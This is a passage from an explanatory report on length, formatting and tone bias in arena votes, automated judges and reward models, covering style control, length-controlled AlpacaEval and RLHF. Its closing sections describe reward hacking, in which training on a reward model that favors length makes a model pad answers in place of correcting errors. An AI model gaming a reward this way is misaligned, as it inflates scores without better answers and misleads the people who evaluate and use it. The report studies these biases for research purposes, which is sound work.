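Each γ is a style coefficient, the weight of one feature. A regression finds the model scores and style coefficients that best fit the votes. It can separate the two because the same models are compared on many questions, and the difference in length between their answers varies. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the regression attributes some of A's wins to length. A's adjusted score then estimates how well it would do if its answers matched its opponents' on all four features.

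LMSYS fitted the model with all four features, with the three Markdown features alone and with length alone:

| Feature | Coefficient with all four | Markdown only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Suppose two models have equal scores, and A's answer is one unit longer than B's but otherwise has the same style. A's chance of winning is then:

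$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.249}} \approx 56\%$$

That is worth about 43 points on Arena's scale. One unit more of lists, headings or bold type would raise A's chance of winning to less than 51%. The extra length needed to gain one unit depends on how much the lengths vary. If the standard deviation were 0.33 (an invented figure), A's answer would have to be twice as long as B's to gain one unit.

The coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111 when LMSYS leaves length out of the regression. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so without length in the regression, the lists coefficient includes part of length's association with winning. The rise gives a rough estimate of this overlap. In an ordinary linear regression, the increase of 0.080 would equal length's coefficient, 0.249, multiplied by the extra length that comes with one more unit of lists, so that extra length would be about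 a third of a unit. Leaving out Markdown raises the coefficient for length only from 0.249 to 0.267, so formatting accounts for little of the association between length and votes.

### Rank changes in 2024

Style control changed the rankings a good deal, as these examples from August 2024 show. All of these models are now old.

| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
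|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Models could share a rank, and at least five tied for sixth place, so a small change in score could move a model several places. Arena has since given every model its own rank, along with the range of ranks compatible with its score.

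Controlling for Markdown alone moved GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length alone, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model's movement also depends on how much its answers differ from its rivals' answers, so a model that uses far more formatting but writes only slightly more will lose more from the Markdown correction than from the length correction.

### Emojis and tone

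In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone to the list of features. A Gemini model classified the tone of each chatbot response on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Length again had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero (−0.004), so voters did not seem to reward them once the regression accounted for the other features.

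Voters tended to prefer answers with a positive tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, possibly because some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them. These win rates do not account for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. The regression accounts for both and still gives small positive coefficients to positive tones and small negative coefficients to neutral and negative tones.

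If Arena corrected only for length and layout, a model could still gain votes through its tone. But correcting for tone as well could hide real differences in quality, because tone and quality may be related. For example, a dismissive answer may also be unhelpful.

### Length and waiting time

The data company Scale AI runs a similar site but collects votes differently. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), people use an ordinary chat application and choose their own model. The application occasionally offers to show them two anonymous answers, one from the model they are using and one from another, and they can decline before seeing either. Scale AI verifies its users and allows each person only one account.

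These voters also favored longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Nearly 89% of the users had a college degree, so this preference is not limited to people with little education.

Scale AI, which controls for length, Markdown and loading time, found that voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Its researchers suggest that people may take a longer wait as a sign that the model is thinking harder. If so, the wait makes an answer seem thorough before they read it. But thinking harder can also improve an answer. Claude models with extended thinking were slower than those without it, but did better on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time could therefore penalise a model for thinking that improved its answer.

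The length and Markdown corrections also affected different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote long answers, fell from first to fourth when Scale AI controlled for length. OpenAI's o3, which often answered without Markdown, rose from ninth to fifth with the Markdown correction but returned to ninth with all three corrections.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick, but it had entered a different version on Arena, under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Arena's statement of 8 April, reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, describes the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its policies and said it would add the publicly available version.

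The experimental version ranked much higher than the released version. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes a ranking without style control, based on votes the company released in July 2025. The experimental version is in the top ten, just above Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Scale AI's site in September, the released version was last of 13 models without style control, while a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash was fifth. The sites have different voters and questions, so the customisation may not explain the whole difference.

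Some evidence suggests that the experimental version's style helped it. Chen and colleagues describe it as one of several models known for their stylistic and emotional appeal, and it fell in the rankings when they controlled for style and tone. However, none of these rankings compares the two versions' answers to the same questions, so they cannot show how much longer or more heavily formatted the experimental version's answers were than the released model's, or whether they were more often wrong.

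Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that wants a score listed before its model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can run a new test. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked scores based on votes from anonymous testing as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes.

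Companies can still test several variants anonymously and release the one that voters like best. The new votes will correct for a variant that was merely lucky in testing, but not for one that won by writing longer or more cheerful answers, because later voters will probably like those too.

### Style control in 2026

Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. One exception is the leaderboard for models that search the web, which Arena returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there. LMArena has published the code that calculates the rankings, including the style-controlled ones.

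Arena has used the same method to correct for other biases. Since May 2026, its rankings have included votes from direct chats that the site converts into comparisons. Arena found that these votes favored the answer on the left, and also favored models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. It added a term to the regression for each bias.

The latest style coefficients Arena has published appear to be from April 2025, since the changelog has no newer ones. Huang and colleagues estimated new coefficients in October 2026, using a much smaller arena of their own. They had ten AI agents each train a language model, then invited people at an AI conference and online to compare the models. In a second round, people compared improved versions of the same models.

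| Feature | Arena, August 2024 | Arena, April 2025 | Huang and colleagues, round 1 | Huang and colleagues, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The new estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, so the differences between the two rounds could be due to chance. But the coefficient for lists is clearly higher than Arena's in both rounds, so Arena's finding that formatting hardly matters once length is accounted for may not hold for other voters and models.

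In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers, so votes cast without reading are unlikely to explain the result.

In their second round, a model trained by GPT-6 Astra scored 1,061 points after style control, about level with the 1,054 for Nvidia's own version of the same model. But in an extra set of 65 head-to-head comparisons, Nvidia's version won 39 and the Astra-trained one won 18. Some of these comparisons involved web search, which the scores exclude. Someone choosing a chatbot gets the answers at their actual length and layout, so the unadjusted score may be the better guide to which one they will like.

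Turning on style control can reorder the whole Compar:IA table. In the live rankings that Zilinskas and colleagues recorded on 27 July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

### Good reasons to prefer a longer answer

All these analyses are observational. Nobody assigned the lengths and layouts at random, so longer answers may have won because they were better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

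Correcting for an answer's position is easier to justify than correcting for its length. Arena can safely remove any advantage an answer gets from being on the left, because position doesn't affect quality. But length can make an answer better by adding information. Suppose a model's answers are usually one unit longer than its rivals', so that style control takes about 43 points off its score. If half of the voters' preference for length comes from the extra information in longer answers, about 21 of those points reflected better answers.

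On Compar:IA, a given difference in length mattered much more when the answers were short. One standard deviation more length went with 45% higher odds of winning among answers of below-average length, but only 6% higher odds among longer ones. This is consistent with voters wanting a complete answer and caring less about text beyond that point, though they might also stop noticing length once both answers are long.

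The votes also suggest that layout works partly through first impressions. With the other measured features held constant, one standard deviation more bold type went with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds when they had asked at least one more. Bold type may matter less once people have spent longer with a model. The difference could also arise because people choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different questions or have received better answers.

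Liu (2026) tried to separate style from quality by looking at closely matched models. Liu predicted the winners of about 98,000 Arena votes from 11 features, mostly about length and layout, without using the answers' content. The AUC was 0.656, where 0.5 is guessing. When the two models had similar overall win rates, the AUC fell to 0.585 and the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of length's apparent influence therefore came from comparisons between stronger and weaker models.

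An AUC of 0.585 is only a little better than guessing. It is too weak to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched, or Liu's description of the top of the leaderboard as a "beauty pageant". Models that are equally good overall can also differ in quality on a single question, and the one with more relevant information on that question may write a longer and more organised answer.

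Researchers can also check the rankings against tests with known correct answers. If style control mainly removed bias, the adjusted rankings should agree better with such tests. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's rankings with seven measures of models' capabilities. On the broadest, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation was 0.717 before any correction, 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after also controlling for length and language. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures, though none of the differences was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against treating the adjusted ranking as the true one, because a model can be good at mathematics and still write unhelpful answers.

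Researchers have to assess answers separately from the votes to find out whether the winning answers are also better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) did this for responses to clinical cases. The preferred responses were longer than the ones they beat, and preference scores were negatively associated with the qualities most important for patients' safety. In that setting, at least, the extra length did not come with safer advice, though this evidence is also observational.

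## Tests of automated judges

Researchers have more control over tests of automated judges than over arena votes. They can add text to an answer without changing anything else, see whether the verdict changes, and repeat this thousands of times at little cost.

### The repeated-list test

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This result helped make automated judges popular, but the paper also reports an early test in which some judges did very badly.

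For the test, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. The answers were to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and they put the rephrased list in front of the original. A list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer answer.

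Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they were not choosing at random.

These judges are long obsolete, but the test is still a useful model because the longer answer is clearly no better, and most readers would find it worse. However, the padding is crude, and a judge that detects repetition may still reward unnecessary new points.

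### Correcting win rates for length

Many developers used AlpacaEval, a cheap automated test, to compare chatbots. A model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own baseline answer. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge assigns to the model's answer being better. AlpacaEval did not correct for length at first, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data analysed. But once the test became a public leaderboard, models could raise their win rates a lot by writing more.

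Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what each model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They began by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\text{length}_m - \text{length}_b}{\text{sd}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

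Here σ is the logistic function, *m* is the model, *b* is the baseline and *x* is the instruction. The θ terms are the overall strengths of the model and the baseline. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The middle term accounts for the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation (sd). The tanh function makes very large differences count for little more than moderate ones. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96, and no difference counts as more than 1.

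The second step sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, its φ is 1 (an invented figure) and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. The judge will choose it about 68% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate will be 50%.

LMSYS later adapted this method for style control on its arena. Style control uses a single length coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate coefficient, φ, for each. A model that wins equally often with its long and short answers therefore loses little from AlpacaEval's correction.

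To see how easily a developer could manipulate the scores, Dubois and colleagues told models to be as concise or as detailed as possible:

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Ordinary | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
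| Claude 2.1 | Ordinary | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction reduced how much one sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's score, from 41 points to about 10. It worked less well for Claude 2.1, which still gained 12 points by going from concise to detailed answers. That isn't necessarily a fault, since the detailed answers may have been better.

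The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet correct for length, and its voters also liked long answers. Since correcting the judge for length still brought the rankings closer, the judge probably favored length even more than the voters did.

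A length correction creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut all of a model's bad answers down to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict many more wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty to keep the regression from giving length too much weight, which reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

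### Length and information

The correction assumes that an answer should get no credit for being longer. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly prefer long answers because they contain more information. They divide the quality that a judge perceives into two parts:

$$\text{quality} \propto \text{desirability} + \text{information mass}$$

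Desirability covers whatever makes an answer acceptable regardless of length, such as being correct, consistent and inoffensive. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues estimate it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is to someone who knows the question.

GPT-4 Turbo did not simply reward length when researchers used it to judge different kinds of answers in separate tests. An answer pasted three times in a row, which added length but no information, won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary answers with a similar amount of information. But when the researchers asked only for detail, the detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones.

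This is the best argument that a preference for length can be reasonable, but entropy does not measure truth. Ten invented details about an explorer's life can be as unpredictable as ten real ones, and the judge will score them lower only if it detects that they are false. If perceived quality is a sum, enough extra information can also outweigh an error, which would explain why GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones in Wu and Aji's experiment.

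Hu and colleagues also proposed AdapAlpaca, which matches answers by length instead of adjusting the win rate afterwards. They had GPT-4 write baseline answers in five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each of a model's answers with a baseline answer from the same band. The table shows how often people and the judge preferred GPT-4's answers under three instructions. The "Enhanced" instruction asked for detail, relevance and logic.

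| Instruction | People | Judge | Judge, length-controlled | People, similar lengths | Judge, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues point out that the length-controlled win rates are far from people's preferences, by 24 points for the concise answers, and conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. This comparison is unfair to the method, which is meant to predict preferences at equal length and so should not match votes on answers of unequal length. Compared with people's choices between answers of similar length, the length-controlled rates are off by about 6, 2 and 10 points. AdapAlpaca's rates are off by about 1 point each, so it is still more accurate.

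Matching the lengths moved each of the people's win rates about halfway to 50%. The remaining gap may come from content, but some of it may still be due to length, because the bands are wide enough that a 60-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one.

The table also gives some reason to doubt that judges favor length more than people do. Going from concise to enhanced answers raised the win rate by 56 points when people judged and by 54 when GPT-4 Turbo did. This could be consistent with the leaderboard results if GPT-4 Turbo favored ordinary detailed answers about as much as people did, but overrated models whose training had made them unusually wordy. People and the judge also sometimes disagreed on individual questions. When asked whether a tweet was offensive, one model wrote more than 575 words. GPT-4 preferred this to a much shorter answer, but people did not.

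### Why recent results disagree

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench and found almost no preference for longer answers. The highest correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was 0.010. They suggest that length bias is now much less of a practical concern.

Soumik found a clear preference in some judges, using the pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of +0.44 could mean 72% against 28%, for example. All five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21, so the age of the models does not explain the disagreement:

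| Judge | Correlation with length on MT-Bench | Preference for the longer answer in expanded pairs | Chose the complete answer over a cut-off copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 100% |

The main difference is where the longer answers came from. Norman and colleagues did not lengthen any answers. They used existing pairs by different models, which also differ in correctness, tone and much else. A mild preference for length may decide the verdict when two answers are otherwise nearly the same, but make little difference when one is obviously better. Bias and quality can also cancel out, so if the longer answers in a set happen to be slightly worse, the verdicts of a judge that favors length could show no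 correlation with length.

The correlations are also surprisingly small. With the 2,391 comparisons in their version of MT-Bench, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, even for a judge that ignored length. All 21 values are about half that size or smaller. The differences between judges therefore mean little, and the way the study calculated the correlations may partly explain why they are so close to zero. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising because they used one set of instructions and turned off or limited the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering.

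Soumik's pairs isolate length better, but not perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, which were supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. The average lengths were 64 and 178 words, and it is hard to add that much text without including something a reader might want, such as an example. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the attempted expansion came out shorter than the original, so the longer answer was the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length.

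With only 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to 0.28 either way. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored longer answers, but Claude's apparent preference for shorter ones could easily be chance. In the 25 cut-off pairs, the complete answer averaged 485 words and the cut-off copy 182. Every judge nearly always chose the complete answer, so even the judges without a general preference for length chose the longer answer when the extra text was needed.

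In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested five judges that accept images as well as text. They added filler sentences by hand to 200 answers without changing the meaning, then had the judges compare the padded answers with the originals in both orders. They also tested whether the judges kept the same preference when two different answers swapped places. The judges did worse on the filler test than on the order test, and some strongly favored the padded answers.

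This test was stricter than Soumik's in one respect, because judges could not declare a tie and had to choose the original to pass. A judge that found both versions equally good would pass about half the time. The order test is easier if one answer is clearly better. The scores are therefore not evidence that length is a bigger problem than order in general. Still, a strong preference for hand-written filler is hard to explain as anything but bias.

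Measured order bias also depends on the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost none when Soumik gave it two identical answers and allowed a tie. It favored one position in about 62% of verdicts on the MT-Bench pairs that Norman and colleagues used.

None of these studies tested a judge released after March 2026. Someone who wants to use a newer judge could test it on pairs like Soumik's. The test takes little time, and its result does not depend on the quality of the longer answers in an existing dataset.

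### Markdown and plain prose

Few researchers seem to have tested judges on answers that differ only in Markdown. Soumik used 50 pairs of Markdown and plain-prose answers, covering ten questions on each of five topics, and showed the judges every pair in both orders. On the same scale as before, +1.00 means the judge chose the Markdown version every time.

| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Coding | Factual questions | Creative writing |
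|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | −0.45 |

Every judge except Llama preferred Markdown to prose more strongly than it preferred longer answers to shorter ones. Llama's two preferences were about equal. Claude showed no clear preference for length, but it chose the Markdown version of every factual answer.

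The pattern across topics suggests that some of the judges' preference for Markdown is reasonable. Headings and code blocks help more in a technical answer than in a story, and Soumik acknowledges that judges may be responding to a real advantage. But two human readers only slightly preferred the Markdown versions, and bullets don't make a factual answer more likely to be true.

These scores also probably overstate how often formatting decides a real comparison. The two versions had the same content, so the judge had little else to compare. When two models write their own answers, differences in content also affect the judge's choice. Formatting will matter most when the models are about equally good, which is also when developers most need an accurate judge.

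### Recognising wrong answers

A judge's preference for Markdown does limited harm if the judge still rejects wrong answers. A direct test would compare a long or well-formatted wrong answer with a short correct one, as Wu and Aji did for length in 2023. The closest test of more recent judges is LLMBar, a set of comparisons in which one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. On the 200 comparisons that Soumik used, the five judges, given basic instructions, chose the better answer between 66.5% and 83.5% of the time. The kind of superficial appeal varies between comparisons, so these scores don't show how many mistakes were due to length or formatting.

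Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, whose 350 comparisons have objectively correct verdicts, in areas such as mathematics and coding. The judges' results differed far more there than on MT-Bench, where the verdicts come from human preferences:

| Judge | Agreement with human preferences (MT-Bench) | Correct verdicts (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
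| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

These percentages exclude comparisons that people marked as ties. Llama matched human preferences about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it misjudged correctness in a third of cases, compared with about one in 28 for Gemini. A developer who checked judges only against human preferences would see almost no difference between them. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one for preferences and one for correctness.

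A judge can show little bias toward formatting or length and still be bad at identifying correct answers. GPT-4o had the weakest preference for Markdown and almost none for length, but it did much worse on JudgeBench than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which strongly favored both. Removing a judge's bias will not make it accurate if it can't solve the problems it is judging.

### Reference answers

A judge that is given a correct answer can check other answers against it instead of relying on how they look. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with ordinary instructions, in 6 when it had to reason step by step first, and in 3 when it had a reference solution. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging had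 misled it.

A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. In one common method, the judge writes its own reference before comparing two answers. GPT-4o chose the correct answer only 56.6% of the time with this method in *JudgeBench* (2024), slightly better than guessing. The questions were hard, and a judge that gets a question wrong compares both answers with an incorrect reference. Newer models can solve more of the questions, so their references should be more useful.

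### Rubrics, reasoning and reversed orders

Soumik compared four remedies that need no reference. The first used a rubric, with the judge scoring accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving a verdict. The second had the judge reason step by step. The third ran each comparison in both orders and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. The fourth combined the other three. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer on LLMBar.

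| Judge | Basic instructions | Rubric | Reasoning | Both orders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |

Reasoning was the safest choice because it made no judge worse, although only Claude's improvement was statistically significant. Judging each pair of answers in both orders lowered every judge's score because it can produce ties, which are always wrong on LLMBar, where one answer is always better.

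On a different test, a set of 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the combined method raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. People had called about a quarter of those pairs a tie, which favors a method that produces ties in doubtful cases.

None of these remedies reliably reduced the preference for longer answers. Reasoning increased it in four of the five judges and left it unchanged in the other:

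| Judge | Basic instructions | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Soumik suggests that more elaborate instructions may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. In the combined method, the rubric may add to this effect, since two of its five criteria are completeness and depth of reasoning, and padding can look like either. If people also favor longer answers, a stronger preference for length could partly explain why the combined method's verdicts match theirs more often.

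Reasoning had more effect on formatting. It reduced the preference for Markdown from +0.68 to +0.49 in Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined method raised Claude's preference from +0.68 to +0.73 and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's only from +0.76 to +0.74.

Even the reduced preferences are large, so Soumik recommends converting answers to the same format before judging them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Converting both answers to plain text would remove the bias completely, but would also destroy tables that make complicated answers readable. A developer could avoid this loss by having the judge assess correctness from the plain text and readability from the formatted version. Asking about accuracy separately also helped GPT-4 in Wu and Aji's experiment.

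## How training on preferences makes answers longer and more formatted

An automated judge that overrates long answers can distort a ranking. A reward model with the same fault does more harm, because training on its scores changes how another model writes.

### From raters' choices to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts with a model already trained to imitate example answers. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. The original model then answers new questions, the reward model scores those answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters usually take no part in this last stage, so nobody corrects the reward model's mistakes.

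Developers also penalise the model for moving too far from where it started, because it might otherwise drift into strange text that happens to score well. Training therefore tries to maximise:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and the distance measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. The best possible solution has a simple form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use in their analysis:

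$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The symbol π(*y* | *x*) stands for the probability that a model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and *r* is the reward. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a number that grows quickly with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Real training only approximates this.

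### How padding can outscore a correction

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's quality plus 0.2 for every 100 words:

$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} + 0.2 \times \frac{\text{words}}{100}$$

A model has drafted a 100-word answer with a wrong date. Many raters did not check dates, so the reward model adds only 0.5 for getting the date right. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

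| Answer | Quality | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft with the wrong date | 1.0 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Date corrected | 1.5 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Wrong date, 300 words of padding | 1.0 | 400 | 1.8 |
| Date corrected, 300 words of padding | 1.5 | 400 | 2.3 |

Padding the wrong answer gets a higher reward than correcting it. Doing both would get the highest reward, but the model can always pad, and it can correct the date only if it has learned the right one.

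The raters' preference for padding is modest here. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.6 means they choose the padded draft over the original about 65% of the time. Training can greatly amplify this preference. If β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a padded answer by *e*³, or about 20. A model that padded 10% of its answers before training would then pad 69% of them, or 98% if β were 0.1.

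Correcting the date multiplies the odds by about 12, which is not much less. But if the starting model gives the right date only 0.1% of the time, training raises that to only 1.2%. Length is easier to learn than correctness because the starting model already produces long answers fairly often. Once a model pads nearly everything, length no longer helps readers pick out good answers, as in the earlier example of writers who padded their short answers.

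### How raters' instructions affect the reward

Written rules can reduce the reward for length by telling raters what to value. In the Nvidia project, raters had to look up facts they were unsure of and choose the shorter of two otherwise equal answers, although good formatting also counted in an answer's favor. Wang and colleagues tried to make serious faults count for more by using the strength of each preference in training:

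$$\text{loss} = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The multiplier *m* is 1 if raters called the chosen answer slightly better, 2 if better and 3 if much better. A strong preference for a correct answer therefore counts three times as much as a slight preference for neater headings. This weighting raised the reward model's score from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, a test in which one answer in each pair is known to be better.

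The rules work only if raters follow them, and the way developers combine votes can discard a careful rater's judgment. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar votes on each pair of answers and dropped the pair if those votes were far apart. Suppose three raters compare the short correct answer about the South Pole with the formatted wrong one. One looks up the date and calls the short answer much better, while the other two skip the search and call the formatted answer slightly better. These votes are too far apart, so the developers drop the pair. If a fourth rater also skips the search and prefers the formatted answer slightly, the developers average the three careless votes and discard the careful one, and the reward model learns to favor the wrong answer.

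Wang and colleagues filtered the data, partly by removing pairs with no clear winner, which raised agreement among raters from 0.489 to 0.878. The filtered data is more consistent, but raters can also agree because they all missed the same error.

### How much of the reward comes from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B, a small and now very old model, on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human raters' choices between answers to general questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by users' votes, and RLCD has better and worse replies that a language model wrote under different instructions.

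The researchers grouped answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and compared each group's average reward before and after training. Better answers of the same length would raise the reward within groups, while a shift toward longer answers would raise the overall average because the groups of longer answers already had higher rewards.

| Preferences | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
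|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |

Few of the trained WebGPT answers were as short as the original ones, so the 2% figure is based on a small overlap in length. The figure was 15% in a version with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. The method also counts anything that comes with longer answers, such as extra useful facts, as an effect of length.

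Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they were to a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Automated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack. The real reward models, which were trained on thousands of preferences, produced similar results of 58%, 63% and 58%.

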